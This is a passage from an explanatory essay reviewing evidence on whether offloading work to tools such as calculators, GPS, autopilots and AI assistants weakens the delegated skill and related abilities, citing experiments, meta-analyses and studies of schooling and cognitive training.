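The quality of the routes changed in a similar way. The two groups who had practised with a pen planned routes 9% and 11% longer than the shortest route anyone had found, and 16% and 18% longer once they lost the pen. The two groups who started without the pen and later got it improved from 14% and 16% to 12%, but the improvement was significant only for the group that had kept its hands still.

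This experiment had no group that worked without a pen throughout, but a second experiment, with 167 students online, did. Instead of using a pen, some students got maps with the important places already highlighted, and some of these maps also showed the order rules and had a box for notes. The average times per map, in seconds, were:

| | Six practice maps | Four test maps |
|---|---|---|
| All aids, then none | 146 | 267 |
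| Only highlighted places, then no aids | 141 | 253 |
| No aids, then all aids | 204 | 142 |
| No aids, then only highlighted places | 209 | 159 |
| No aids throughout | 236 | 218 |

On the test maps, students who had lost the aids took significantly longer, by about 40 seconds, than those who had never had them. Their routes were also somewhat longer, but not significantly.

The two groups that lost their aids were also slower than complete beginners. They took about 260 seconds, although they had already planned six routes with help, while the three groups that started without aids averaged about 216 seconds on their practice maps. Lack of practice might explain why the two groups were slower than students who had already planned six routes in their heads, but not why they were slower than beginners. Practice with the aids may therefore have been worse preparation than no practice at all,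 as you would expect if the old strategy got in the way.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the beginners did different maps (though the researchers had chosen them to be comparable) and did them earlier in the session, when they were less tired. In the first experiment, the corresponding gap was smaller, about 17 seconds.

Working memory seems to have helped people adapt to losing the tool. In the first experiment, people with average or low spatial working memory slowed down much more when they lost the pen than similar people in the other groups sped up when they got it. The difference was not significant among people with high working memory. In the second experiment, verbal working memory had a similar relationship with how long people took to type out their routes. Florean and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants for these analyses. Nothing in the results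 suggests that using the tool had reduced working memory.

The second task here was the same as the first but without the tool, so the loss was in doing the delegated skill unaided, not in an adjacent skill. The sessions lasted about 50 to 80 minutes, and people had only a few maps to adjust, so they might have recovered after ten more maps.

In the second experiment, all the students who did the test maps without aids had essentially the same task. On a seven-point scale, those who had lost their aids rated its difficulty at 5.1 and 5.4 on average, compared with 4.7 for those who had never had any, and they also reported putting in more effort. So a period of help can make ordinary unaided work feel harder. This could make people less willing to do it, which would be an effect on thinking dispositions. People have given up sooner after help from AI, but Florean and colleagues did not measure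 whether their students were more inclined to give up.

### Feeling more knowledgeable after a search

The last effect is on metacognition, people's judgement of what they know and can do. In experiments published by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil in 2015, people who had searched online for explanations then rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated topics. Adrian Ward reported in 2021 that using a search engine made people overconfident about what they knew.

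Fisher found that people who had looked up one topic felt better informed about unrelated topics, even though the search had taught them nothing about those topics. People may partly mistake easy access to information for knowing it. But they gave these ratings soon after searching, so the result does not show how long the extra confidence lasts.

Florean and colleagues note that findings like these "have not always been replicated". But the two papers they cite report failed replications of Sparrow's colour-naming experiment, which did not test whether a search inflates confidence.

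Overconfidence does not clearly belong to any of the four levels. People who overrate their knowledge have not lost a skill or a basic ability. Overconfidence is most likely to affect their thinking dispositions, since people who believe they already understand a subject have less reason to check their facts or study it further. It could also counteract the tendency to keep using a tool, because people who trust their own memory tend to set fewer reminders. Someone who feels knowledgeable after a search might try the next question without looking anything up, and get it wrong.

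## Did calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots weaken related abilities?

People have used some tools for decades, and researchers have compared heavy users with light users or non-users. Most of these comparisons show cause and effect less clearly than a randomized experiment would. But they cover skills that people use outside the laboratory, and they cover longer periods, which matters because a laboratory session of an hour or so can't show what years of relying on a tool would do.

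### Calculators

Many teachers distrusted calculators when they reached classrooms in the 1970s. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a magazine survey from the middle of that decade in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. A common fear was that pupils would depend on them and forget their arithmetic.

With calculators, the delegated skill is computation, such as working out 23 × 47. Solving word problems is an adjacent skill, because the pupil still has to decide which numbers to multiply. Estimation, such as judging that the answer should be near 1,000, is also adjacent.

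In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 studies. In 2003, Aimee Ellington published another, of 54 mostly later studies. The studies typically compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who learned the same mathematics without them. The *Maths Evidence Review*, produced for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, gives both sets of results in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the pupils with calculators.

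| | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Computation, calculator allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The first row shows no sign of harm to pupils' unaided performance at the delegated skill. An effect of 0.14 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The second row mainly shows that calculators help pupils while they are using them.

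Calculator use has a small positive effect on problem solving, the measure of spillover to other skills. Hembree and Dessart's figure comes from tests without calculators. Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (2000), which preceded her article, also found better problem solving among calculator users when the test did not allow calculators. This may be because pupils who spend less time on long multiplication have more time to practise solving problems.

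Ellington thought the gain might be largest where teachers had materials designed around the calculator. But the materials themselves may have helped, and a comparison with ordinary lessons can't separate their effect from the calculator's.

### The fourth-grade exception

Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in Grade 4, when children are nine or ten. Pupils who had used calculators did worse at computation without them by 0.15 standard deviations, which would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), the dissertation on which the 1986 article was based, Hembree concluded that sustained use in that grade "appears to damage students' basic skills".

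Hembree found harm only in Grade 4. The estimate rests on seven results and may be due to chance, since one grade can come out badly by chance when researchers look at many separately. Perhaps fourth graders are still mastering written arithmetic and need the practice, but then third graders should have suffered as well.

Later evidence is mixed. Ellington describes a 1997 update by Brian Smith that covered 24 studies and found no significant effect on achievement in Grades 4 to 6, although Smith missed some relevant studies. In her own analysis, calculators neither helped nor harmed the paper-and-pencil computation of average pupils up to Grade 8.

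However, EEF cites an analysis of international test results from 2007. At about age ten, pupils in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use scored lower than pupils in countries that restricted or banned it. At about fourteen, pupils in the unrestricted countries scored higher than those in countries with a ban. This is weak evidence about calculators because countries differ in many other ways, but the lower scores were in the same age group as Hembree's exception.

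### Pupils still learned arithmetic

Hembree's favourable conclusion applies to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". Teachers still taught arithmetic by hand and pupils still practised it, so the studies do not show what would happen if calculators replaced those lessons.

Pupils can have calculators available without becoming dependent on them, at least when they are also taught good methods of their own. In the Calculator-Aware Number project, pupils in England had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to judge when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up that EEF describes, Kenneth Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it and used calculators less often than pupils from other schools.

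Jones and Tanner (1998) compared the basic skills of 1,545 students in three groups, based on how much their calculator use was restricted or discouraged. The groups' average scores were 27.8, 28.4 and 28.0, and the differences were not significant. If calculators steadily weakened arithmetic skills, the students who could use them most freely should have scored lower than the others.

The clearest sign of harm to a related skill comes from a study of Spanish third graders, *Impact of hand-held calculator onto the primary mathematical education* (1994). Pupils whose lessons fully integrated calculators became worse at estimation than the comparison pupils. They were better at computation, but they could use calculators in part of the final testing, which may explain some of that gain. The two groups did not differ in problem solving or general mathematical performance.

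Calculator use could plausibly weaken estimation. Someone who multiplies 23 by 47 in her head may start with 20 × 50, while someone who types in the numbers does not need to. But this was one study, and it did not assign pupils at random. Hembree's meta-analysis found a positive but not statistically significant effect on estimation.

Researchers know much less about how long any of these effects last. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended. Too few tested them again later, or in other subjects such as physics, to support a conclusion about whether the effects last or extend to those subjects.

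### Satellite navigation

A calculator takes over one step of a problem, but a navigation system can take over nearly the whole task of finding the way. Kelly and Burkell point out that pupils usually learn arithmetic before they are allowed to use a calculator, whereas new drivers may use navigation systems from the start and never learn to manage without them.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies of adults and older teenagers and combined the numbers from 18 of them. They looked at three outcomes:

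| | Typical measure | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | Pointing towards places or drawing a map of an area | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction | Questionnaire about one's own ability | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | Time, distance or errors on the way to a destination | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The first two correlations are small. GPS use accounts for about 3% of the differences between people in environmental knowledge and about 6% of those in sense of direction. The wayfinding result provides almost no evidence about lost skills, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using the GPS and so didn't measure how well they could navigate without it.

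The figure for environmental knowledge also combines two different questions. In the experiments, some people explored a place with GPS and others without it, and then everyone answered questions about it. Two of the six experiments found that the GPS group had learned less, two found that it did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one of the experiments where the GPS group did better, people could still use the GPS during the test.

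When the GPS group did worse, they may have learned less about that particular place rather than become poorer navigators. A driver who follows spoken instructions across a city may arrive with little idea of its layout, much as students remembered less of the trivia they expected a computer to save. This doesn't show whether he would also find it harder to learn another city without GPS.

The surveys come closer to showing whether satellite navigation weakens related abilities. Participants reported how much they used GPS in daily life and then completed spatial tasks, usually in a virtual environment. In all four of the review's surveys of environmental knowledge, heavier users did worse.

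An experiment that Iveta Fajnerová and colleagues published in 2018 is a better test of cause and effect. For three months, people navigated real places for about three hours a week with smart glasses that displayed GPS directions. Afterwards, they were no worse at finding routes or sensing where things were than people who had gone without the aid. Of the studies in the review, this one comes closest to the months-long experiment on email assistants. But Miola and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with a decade of driving.

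The rest of the evidence is not strong either. Miola and colleagues judged that only seven of the 23 studies had a low risk of bias. The tasks varied widely, and few experiments reported how reliable their measures were.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

As with surveys of AI use, cause and effect may be reversed. People with a poor sense of direction have good reason to use GPS, and Miola and colleagues suggest they may use it for reassurance. They think the influence probably goes both ways, with weak navigators using GPS more and then getting less practice.

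Some evidence suggests that worry about getting lost leads people to use GPS. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS also report more anxiety about finding their way, explore less, and are more likely to think that navigation ability is fixed. But these correlations don't show whether anxiety leads to GPS use or the reverse, since a person who has always had GPS may feel anxious without it.

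The same problem affects the study that comes closest to measuring spillover. In 2019, Ian Ruginski and colleagues asked people how often they used GPS when travelling and gave them tests of mental rotation (imagining an object turned to a new angle) and perspective-taking (imagining how a scene would look from somewhere else). Neither test involved travelling. People who used GPS more did worse on both tests and learned the layout of a virtual environment less well.

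People use mental rotation for much more than navigation, for example to fit suitcases into a car or assemble a bookcase from a diagram. If following a GPS weakened it, they would also get worse at tasks like these.

Ruginski and colleagues used a statistical model in which GPS use affects mental rotation and perspective-taking, which in turn affect how well people learn a layout. The data fitted this model, but the researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not establish whether GPS use or differences in spatial ability came first. People who have always struggled to rotate objects in their heads may rely on GPS because they find maps hard to read. Asking people only how often they use GPS is also a crude measure of how much navigating they hand over.

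Following people over time helps show whether heavy GPS use comes before worse spatial memory or after it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

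Thirteen people is a very small sample for a result of this kind. A correlation of −0.6, for example, would be strong by the standards of psychology, but with 13 people its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to −0.1. One or two unusual drivers could change the result. The researchers also did not decide who would use GPS, so drivers whose spatial memory was already fading may have begun to use it more.

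The same study counts against the simplest reverse explanation, that poor navigators seek out GPS. If they did, people with the most GPS experience should have rated their own sense of direction as worse. Miola and colleagues report that neither GPS experience nor reliance on GPS was significantly linked to worse ratings, although a separate measure of dependence on GPS was. Over the three years, GPS use also did not significantly predict any change in these ratings. GPS users may have declined without noticing, or the decline may not have been real.

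Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm from offloading "mainly speculative", which still seems fair for navigation. A harmful effect is plausible, and the three-year follow-up is a reason to look for one in a study with many more drivers, but it does not establish that the effect exists.

How people use satellite navigation may also matter. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves did better on a map task, even though they also reported depending on it more. Someone who checks the map to see where the river is does more of the navigating than someone who only waits for the next instruction to turn. But here too, people may look at maps more because they are already good with them.

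### Autopilots

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, while its flight computer and map display help the crew keep track of where the aircraft is and what it should do next. When pilots have to fly without these aids, they must control the aircraft by hand and also work out its position and next step themselves.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks such as tracking their position without the map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognizing instrument failures.

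Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, regard aviation as the best-established example of this kind of loss. They also point to mind-wandering, which automation increases. In Casner's study, pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Automation may therefore harm these skills less when pilots keep following what it does and thinking about what should happen next. The study can't prove this, because pilots who are less skilled at the thinking tasks may also find it harder to stay engaged.

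The pilots had delegated much of the thinking to the automation as well as the hand movements, so the decline in their thinking does not show spillover to skills they had kept. Tracking the aircraft's position, for example, is a delegated skill if a map display normally does it. The study does show that some parts of a delegated job can decline much more than others. Testing only how smoothly the pilots handled the controls would have suggested that automation had done little harm.

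The study also compared different skills in the same pilots and had no matching group who had spent their careers flying with less automation. Some of the thinking tasks may be hard for any pilot. Casner's results are consistent with these skills having decayed, but measuring the decay would require earlier scores from the same pilots.

### Typing Chinese by sound

Most people in mainland China type by entering a word's pronunciation in Latin letters, a system called pinyin, and choosing the right character from a list. The skill they hand over is producing the character from memory. A child must know how a character's strokes fit together to write it by hand, but she only needs to know how it sounds and recognize it to type it.

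Pinyin typing might weaken children's reading, because writing Chinese characters by hand is one of the ways they learn the characters' shapes. Li Hai Tan and colleagues tested 5,851 primary-school children in Beijing, Guangzhou and Jining for *China's language input system in the digital age affects children's reading development* (2013). Children who used pinyin typing more had lower reading scores.

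The paper's title overstates the evidence. The researchers did not assign children to type or to write by hand, so poor readers may have spent more time on phones and computers for other reasons. Or the devices may have taken time away from books, in which case a different way of typing would have had the same effect. Typing by sound also gives some practice in reading, since the child has to pick the right character from several that are pronounced alike, so it would probably harm handwriting more than reading.

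A better test would have some children type by sound and others by the shape of the character, which some Chinese keyboards allow, while both groups spent equal time on devices. If only those who typed by sound fell behind in reading, the likely cause would be the lost practice with shapes.

### Technology use in old age

Calculators and GPS each do one kind of work. If years of offloading weakened basic cognitive abilities, the effect might be clearest in older people who use many digital devices, because their memory and attention are already under strain.

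A 2025 meta-analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among people who used technology such as computers, smartphones and the internet than among those who did not. The odds of impairment, meaning the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, were 0.42 times as high among users. Margondai and colleagues treat this as the largest body of evidence against "digital dementia", the idea that using digital technology weakens cognition.

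But selection could produce a difference of this size even if technology protected no one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 older people have some impairment and that using a computer has no effect on the mind. Of the 800 healthy people, 70% use a computer, compared with only 50% of those with impairment, because some of them found it too confusing and gave up.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Odds of impairment |
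|---|---|---|---|
| Computer users | 100 | 560 | 0.18 |
| Non-users | 100 | 240 | 0.42 |

The odds among users are then 0.43 times those among non-users, almost exactly the ratio the meta-analysis found. Money, education and good health could widen the gap, since each makes people more likely to own a computer and less likely to develop dementia.

Benge and Scullin found that the link remained when studies adjusted for things like education, income and health. Studies that followed people over time also found slower decline among users. This makes selection less likely to be the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Dementia usually develops over many years, and someone in its early stages may stop using a computer long before a doctor or a memory test detects anything.

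Even if technology does protect people, offloading may not be the reason. A retired teacher who starts making video calls learns a new skill and talks to her grandchildren more often. Either could be good for her, while the reminders on her phone might have no effect or even be slightly harmful. The studies mostly recorded whether people used technology, not how much mental work they handed over to it.

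The result is still some evidence against the larger fear that ordinary use of digital tools severely damages memory or attention in general. A benefit or a selection effect could easily hide a small harm, but to hide a severe one it would have to be even larger than the harm.

### What the affected skills share

The related skills that declined, or seem to have declined, usually depended on a mental step that the tool had taken over. Mental arithmetic and estimation both require a sense of how large a number should be. Drivers without GPS have to keep track of which way they are facing, and they need the same information to draw a map afterwards. Handwriting and reading both depend on knowing the shapes of characters. By contrast, pupils who used calculators did not get worse at problem solving, where they still had to choose which numbers to multiply.

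According to Thorndike's idea of common elements, giving up practice at one task should hurt performance at another only through the elements the two share. The harm should also depend on whether people practise those elements elsewhere. The English pupils with calculators still did plenty of mental arithmetic, so they lost little relevant practice.

However, the explanation is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Because there is no agreed way to count shared elements, researchers can find something in common between almost any two skills that a study has linked. Word problems also contain arithmetic, so if pupils had become worse at them, the shared arithmetic would have seemed an obvious reason.

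Several of the losses are also so close to the delegated skill that it is debatable whether they count as spillover. Knowing which way one is facing is arguably part of navigating, and keeping track of the aircraft's position is certainly part of flying. Mental rotation is the clearest case of an ability people use in many tasks unrelated to GPS. But Ruginski and colleagues tested people only once, so it is still unclear whether GPS weakens it.

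## If training rarely spreads to other abilities, should disuse?

Studies of older tools rarely measured basic cognitive abilities well enough to show whether the tools had weakened them. But psychologists have spent decades trying to strengthen these abilities through practice, mostly without success, so perhaps a lack of practice wouldn't weaken them much either.

Cash and colleagues make an argument of this kind about AI. It has three steps:

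1. Training makes people better at the task they train on but hardly changes their basic abilities.
2. The effects of losing practice should be as narrow as the effects of gaining it.
3. So people who offload work to AI will lose the skills they offload and little else.

They don't spell out the second step, but their conclusion depends on it. They are also tentative, writing that basic abilities "may be less likely" to suffer than skills, or may at least suffer less, and that it is far too early to be certain about long-term effects. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, a news article about their paper, Dolan (2026) is a little firmer and writes that the "underlying mental hardware" will probably stay intact.

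### What training improves

Training working memory usually means doing memory exercises on a computer. In one common exercise, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined several meta-analyses of such programmes. They counted better scores on memory tests as near transfer, and better scores on tests of reasoning, language or mental speed as far transfer. The average gains over control groups, in standard deviations, were:

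| | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only studies with active control groups | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 |

People in an active control group do some other demanding activity, so they also expect to improve. Without such a group, researchers can mistake the effect of that expectation for an effect of the training. On the strictest estimate, training would move an average person to about the 58th percentile on memory tests and barely improve their reasoning or language.

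Other activities thought to improve the mind do no better. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report far-transfer estimates between −0.03 and 0.01 for music lessons, chess, video games and exercise games, after the same two corrections. The chess estimate comes from only three samples. Musicians tend to have higher general ability than other people, but Sala and Gobet (2019), in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, think this is because intelligent people are more likely to take up music and succeed at it. They cite a study of twins in which those with musical training had the same IQ as their untrained co-twins.

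Some researchers dispute that far transfer is zero, though even the favourable averages are small. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses Sala and Gobet's own data, reports a significant benefit of music lessons, and attributes their null result partly to a failure to separate near from far transfer. For working-memory training, von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change*, list several meta-analyses with far-transfer effects of about 0.2 and others with none. They also warn that the individual studies are small, typically with no more than 30 people per group, which gives a study slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

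To explain why gains stay narrow, von Bastian and colleagues distinguish capacity from efficiency. A weightlifter can increase her capacity by building muscle, or her efficiency by learning to use leverage to lift more with the muscle she has. They find little convincing evidence that cognitive training increases capacity, and much more evidence that it helps people use their existing capacity efficiently.

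An extreme case is S.F., a runner who practised remembering strings of digits for two years. He went from recalling 7 digits to 79 by grouping them into running times he already knew. His memory for letters did not improve, because he couldn't turn letters into running times. If he had stopped practising, he might have lost his skill with digits, but there is no obvious reason why his memory for letters would have got worse.

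Some gains in efficiency could spread further, and so could their loss. Von Bastian and colleagues point out that once a mental process becomes automatic, it can free up effort in many tasks. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can give her attention to the rest of a problem. If she forgot most of her multiplication tables, she would find it harder to check an invoice, compare two phone contracts or follow a colleague's estimate, and she might reasonably feel that she had become worse at thinking, even if her working memory were intact.

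### What shared elements predict about loss

The standard explanation for narrow transfer is still Thorndike's idea of common elements, which he published with Robert Woodworth in 1901. It holds that training on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, which can be facts, habits or mental steps. In an example from Sala and colleagues, analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus because the two overlap, but Latin sentence structure should not.

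As with older tools, a loss should spread only through shared elements that people no longer practise enough elsewhere. Suppose a project manager used to spend five hours a week on emails and three on reports, and an assistant now writes all the emails. With these invented numbers, her weekly practice changes as follows:

| Element | Tasks that use it | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
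| Finding the right tone for an annoyed client | Emails | 5 | 0 |
| Putting points in a sensible order | Emails and reports | 8 | 3 |
| Explaining a budget table | Reports | 3 | 3 |

She should get worse at finding the right tone. She may also get somewhat worse at ordering points, which would weaken her reports even though she still writes them herself. Her explanations of budgets should be as good as before. She uses working memory in almost everything she does, including following a conversation and planning a journey, and emails are a small part of that practice. According to the theory, her working memory should therefore decline little, if at all, unless the assistant takes over much of the rest as well.

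This supports the second step of the argument but creates a problem for the third. Near transfer occurs even on the strictest estimate. If losses mirror gains, people should also lose some of their adjacent skills, and "little else" is too optimistic. Cash and colleagues divide cognition into skills and basic abilities, which makes it easy to overlook skills that people didn't offload but that depended on the same practice as the ones they did.

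It is hard to predict which skills these are. Later versions of the theory replaced identical knowledge with shared mental processes, and researchers often guess at those from correlations, assuming that two tests draw on the same process if people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. But von Bastian and colleagues cite working-memory studies in which training on one task did not help with another, even though scores on the two were strongly correlated. So even if good writers tend to reason well, it doesn't follow that people who stop writing will reason worse.

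### How much of an unused skill is really gone?

Cash and colleagues expect the delegated skill itself to decay. They cite the "new theory of disuse" that the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1992, which distinguishes storage strength, how firmly someone has learned something, from retrieval strength, how easily it comes to mind at the moment.

A memory's storage strength and retrieval strength can differ. If someone used a bank card for ten years and then replaced it, the old PIN has high storage strength, but after a while she may be unable to recall it. The number of today's parking space is easy to recall now, but its storage strength is low and she will have forgotten it by next week. In the Bjorks' theory, retrieval strength falls when people stop using what they learned, especially if they learn something newer that competes with it, but storage strength does not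 fall.

The theory therefore predicts quick relearning. After a year with an assistant, the manager's first few emails might be slow and awkward, but she should regain her old standard much faster than a beginner could reach it. The theory also implies that practice strengthens storage most when retrieval has become difficult, so those first awkward emails would be especially useful. A graduate who has always used an assistant has much less to recover and would have to learn the skill almost from the start.

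A test on the first day without an assistant measures retrieval strength, so it can make a loss look more permanent than it is. Counting how many emails people must write to regain their old scores would better show how lasting the loss is. But nobody can observe storage strength directly, so the claim that it never falls is hard to test. The theory also covers only things people have learned, so it doesn't predict whether a capacity like working memory would shrink if people used it less.

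### Adding practice and taking it away

The second step of the argument assumes that if adding practice has little effect on other abilities, removing it will too. The training studies are weak evidence for this because they added so little practice. According to von Bastian and colleagues, many programmes have 10 to 20 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes each, or about 3 to 20 hours in total. An adult is awake for almost 6,000 hours a year and uses working memory for much of that time. Training exercises are more demanding than most of daily life, but 20 hours is about a third of one percent of those waking hours.

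The effect of practice may also level off. If you are on your feet all day, a few extra flights of stairs won't make your legs much stronger, but several weeks in bed will make them weaker. A researcher who tested only the extra stairs would find no effect and could wrongly conclude that leg strength doesn't depend on use. If working memory is like this, a busy adult who gained nothing from training could still lose some capacity after a large enough drop in mental work.

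But delegating emails is much more like skipping some stairs than like staying in bed. The manager still has to run meetings, settle disputes and use her memory in daily life. For an adult who offloads one kind of work and keeps doing the rest, the argument gives good reason to expect little or no damage to basic abilities. It is much less reassuring about someone who stops doing most kinds of mental work, since no training study tested anything comparable. The figures in Sala and colleagues' analysis also come from tests taken right after training ended, while the worry about AI is about years of use.

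### Schooling is a much larger dose

Children spend years doing demanding mental work at school, so schooling is a better test of whether large amounts of practice can change general abilities. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 results from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They estimate that each additional year of education raises cognitive test scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

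More intelligent pupils tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies designed to account for this. For example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1960s, at different times in different places. Researchers compared the scores of young men entering military service and estimated a gain of about 3.7 points per extra year of schooling.

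The size of the gain depends on the kind of study:

| Extra year | How researchers estimate its effect | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | Comparing children born on either side of the entry cut-off date | 5.23 |
| A longer period of basic education | Using changes in the law | 2.06 |
| A year of higher education | Adjusting for scores on an earlier test | 1.20 |

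*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, which sets out these three estimates, questions whether the last is above zero. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for it can leave some of the original difference between people who go to university and people who don't. The first estimate also needs care, because 38 of the 86 results came from tests of things that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic. Children in those studies took the later tests at about age ten on average, while people in the studies of changes in the law were nearly 48.

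Sala and Gobet argue that if years of school raise general ability only slightly, a few hours of training could hardly do more. That is a good argument against brain-training games, but it is less reassuring about disuse, because a few points a year could matter over a whole childhood if the gains add up. So the first step of the argument, that training rarely spreads to other abilities, holds for short training programmes but is less secure for years of mental work.

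### General ability or particular skills?

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad category of test they examined, but pupils could have made many separate improvements rather than become better at thinking in general. For example, learning more words helps on a vocabulary test, and learning to group items helps on a memory test.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people in Scotland to examine whether schooling improves general cognitive ability or only particular skills. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in 1947, and they took ten cognitive tests at about 70. The researchers compared statistical models in which schooling improved general ability, and through it all ten scores, with one in which it improved only particular skills. All the models adjusted for the score at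 age 11, and the one with only particular skills fitted the data best.

In that model, schooling had direct links with seven of the ten tests. The other three all test working memory: repeating digits backwards, sorting mixed-up letters and numbers, and reproducing a sequence of positions. This fits Cash and colleagues' suspicion that basic abilities are hard to change. But the seven linked tests included puzzles with abstract patterns and a test of matching symbols quickly, which are not school subjects. Schooling seems to help with abilities that teachers don't teach, even if it does not increase working memory.

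This could happen in at least two ways. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, knowledge from school may give people better strategies for remembering and reasoning, which would make them more efficient, or the mental stimulation may itself affect how the brain develops, which might increase their capacity. Either way, a pupil who had an assistant do most of her schoolwork could miss out on improvements in things she never asked it to do, leaving her scores lower than they could have been even if they never fell.

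The long-term results for adults are more encouraging. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that the benefits of schooling lasted across people's lives, although most adults stopped doing schoolwork decades ago. If these abilities needed constant practice of the same kind, the gains should have faded. But people with more education may have kept them up through more demanding jobs. If so, an assistant that took over the demanding parts could still do harm.

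### What happened when schools closed

School closures during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to testing the effect of removing practice. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) compared 104 German secondary-school pupils tested in 2020, about six months into the pandemic, with 104 who took the same test in 2002. The pupils were matched on sex, grade and type of class, and were about the same age. The 2020 group averaged 104.7 on general intelligence and the 2002 group 112.3. The largest gap was in memory, at almost 12 points, while creativity scores were practically the same.

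A fall of more than 7 points after a few months of disrupted schooling is larger than we would expect if a full year of schooling adds 1 to 5 points, so part of the gap probably has another cause. The two groups took the test 18 years apart, and because the pandemic affected every school, there was no comparison group of pupils with normal schooling.

The researchers also compared pupils in special classes for the gifted across three years. Their average scores were 118.4 in 2002, 123.1 in about 2012 and 116.5 in 2020. The 2020 pupils scored significantly lower than the 2012 pupils, but not significantly lower than the 2002 pupils. The two groups tested before the pandemic differed by almost 5 points, so a gap of 7 points is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears.

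Breit and colleagues retested many of the 2020 pupils the following summer, after another school year with months of remote lessons. Scores rose by about as much as people normally gain from taking the same test twice. The pupils were still behind earlier groups but had not fallen further behind.

Results from Ethiopia, where schools closed for nearly 40 weeks, do not fit a general decline. *Assessing the influence of COVID-19 lockdown measures on cognition and behavior* compares surveys of schoolchildren from November 2019 and November 2020. After the closure, scores were 0.27 standard deviations lower on a test of attention, but 0.26 higher on working memory and 0.36 higher on non-verbal reasoning. Some children took the tests in both surveys, so practice may have raised their later scores. Like the German study, this one can't separate the effect of lost lessons from the effects of everything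 else that changed that year.

### Children and the willingness to try

Cash and colleagues leave open whether offloading in early childhood has different effects. The training studies don't suggest that it would. In Sala and colleagues' analysis, typically developing children gained 0.45 standard deviations on memory tests and adults gained 0.20, but before any corrections their far transfer was about the same, at 0.13 and 0.12. The reason for concern is that the gains from schooling look largest for young children, though differences between the studies may explain some of that. Children are also still acquiring most of the skills that an adult could relearn, so the Bjorks' theory is less reassuring for them.

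The argument from training does not apply to thinking dispositions at any age. Researchers in these studies measured how well people did on tests, and people who volunteer for hours of training exercises are presumably willing to make an effort. Doing well on a test is different from being willing to keep working at a hard problem when an assistant could solve it, and people have given up sooner after help from AI.

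A change in disposition could also weaken many skills without any transfer between tasks. If the manager lost patience with difficult work in general, she might start avoiding reports, negotiations and budgets as well as emails. Her skills in all of them could then decline from lack of practice, even if her working memory stayed the same.

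## What happens to the skills people hand over to AI?

Losing a skill to AI can affect other skills only if the first skill has actually weakened. If the project manager can still write emails as well as she did before a year with an assistant, there is little reason to check whether her report writing has suffered.

Most experiments on AI study people who are still learning a skill, such as pupils practising algebra, and test whether they learn less when a chatbot helps. The results therefore apply more directly to a graduate who has always had an assistant than to someone who wrote her own emails for years before using one.

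### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

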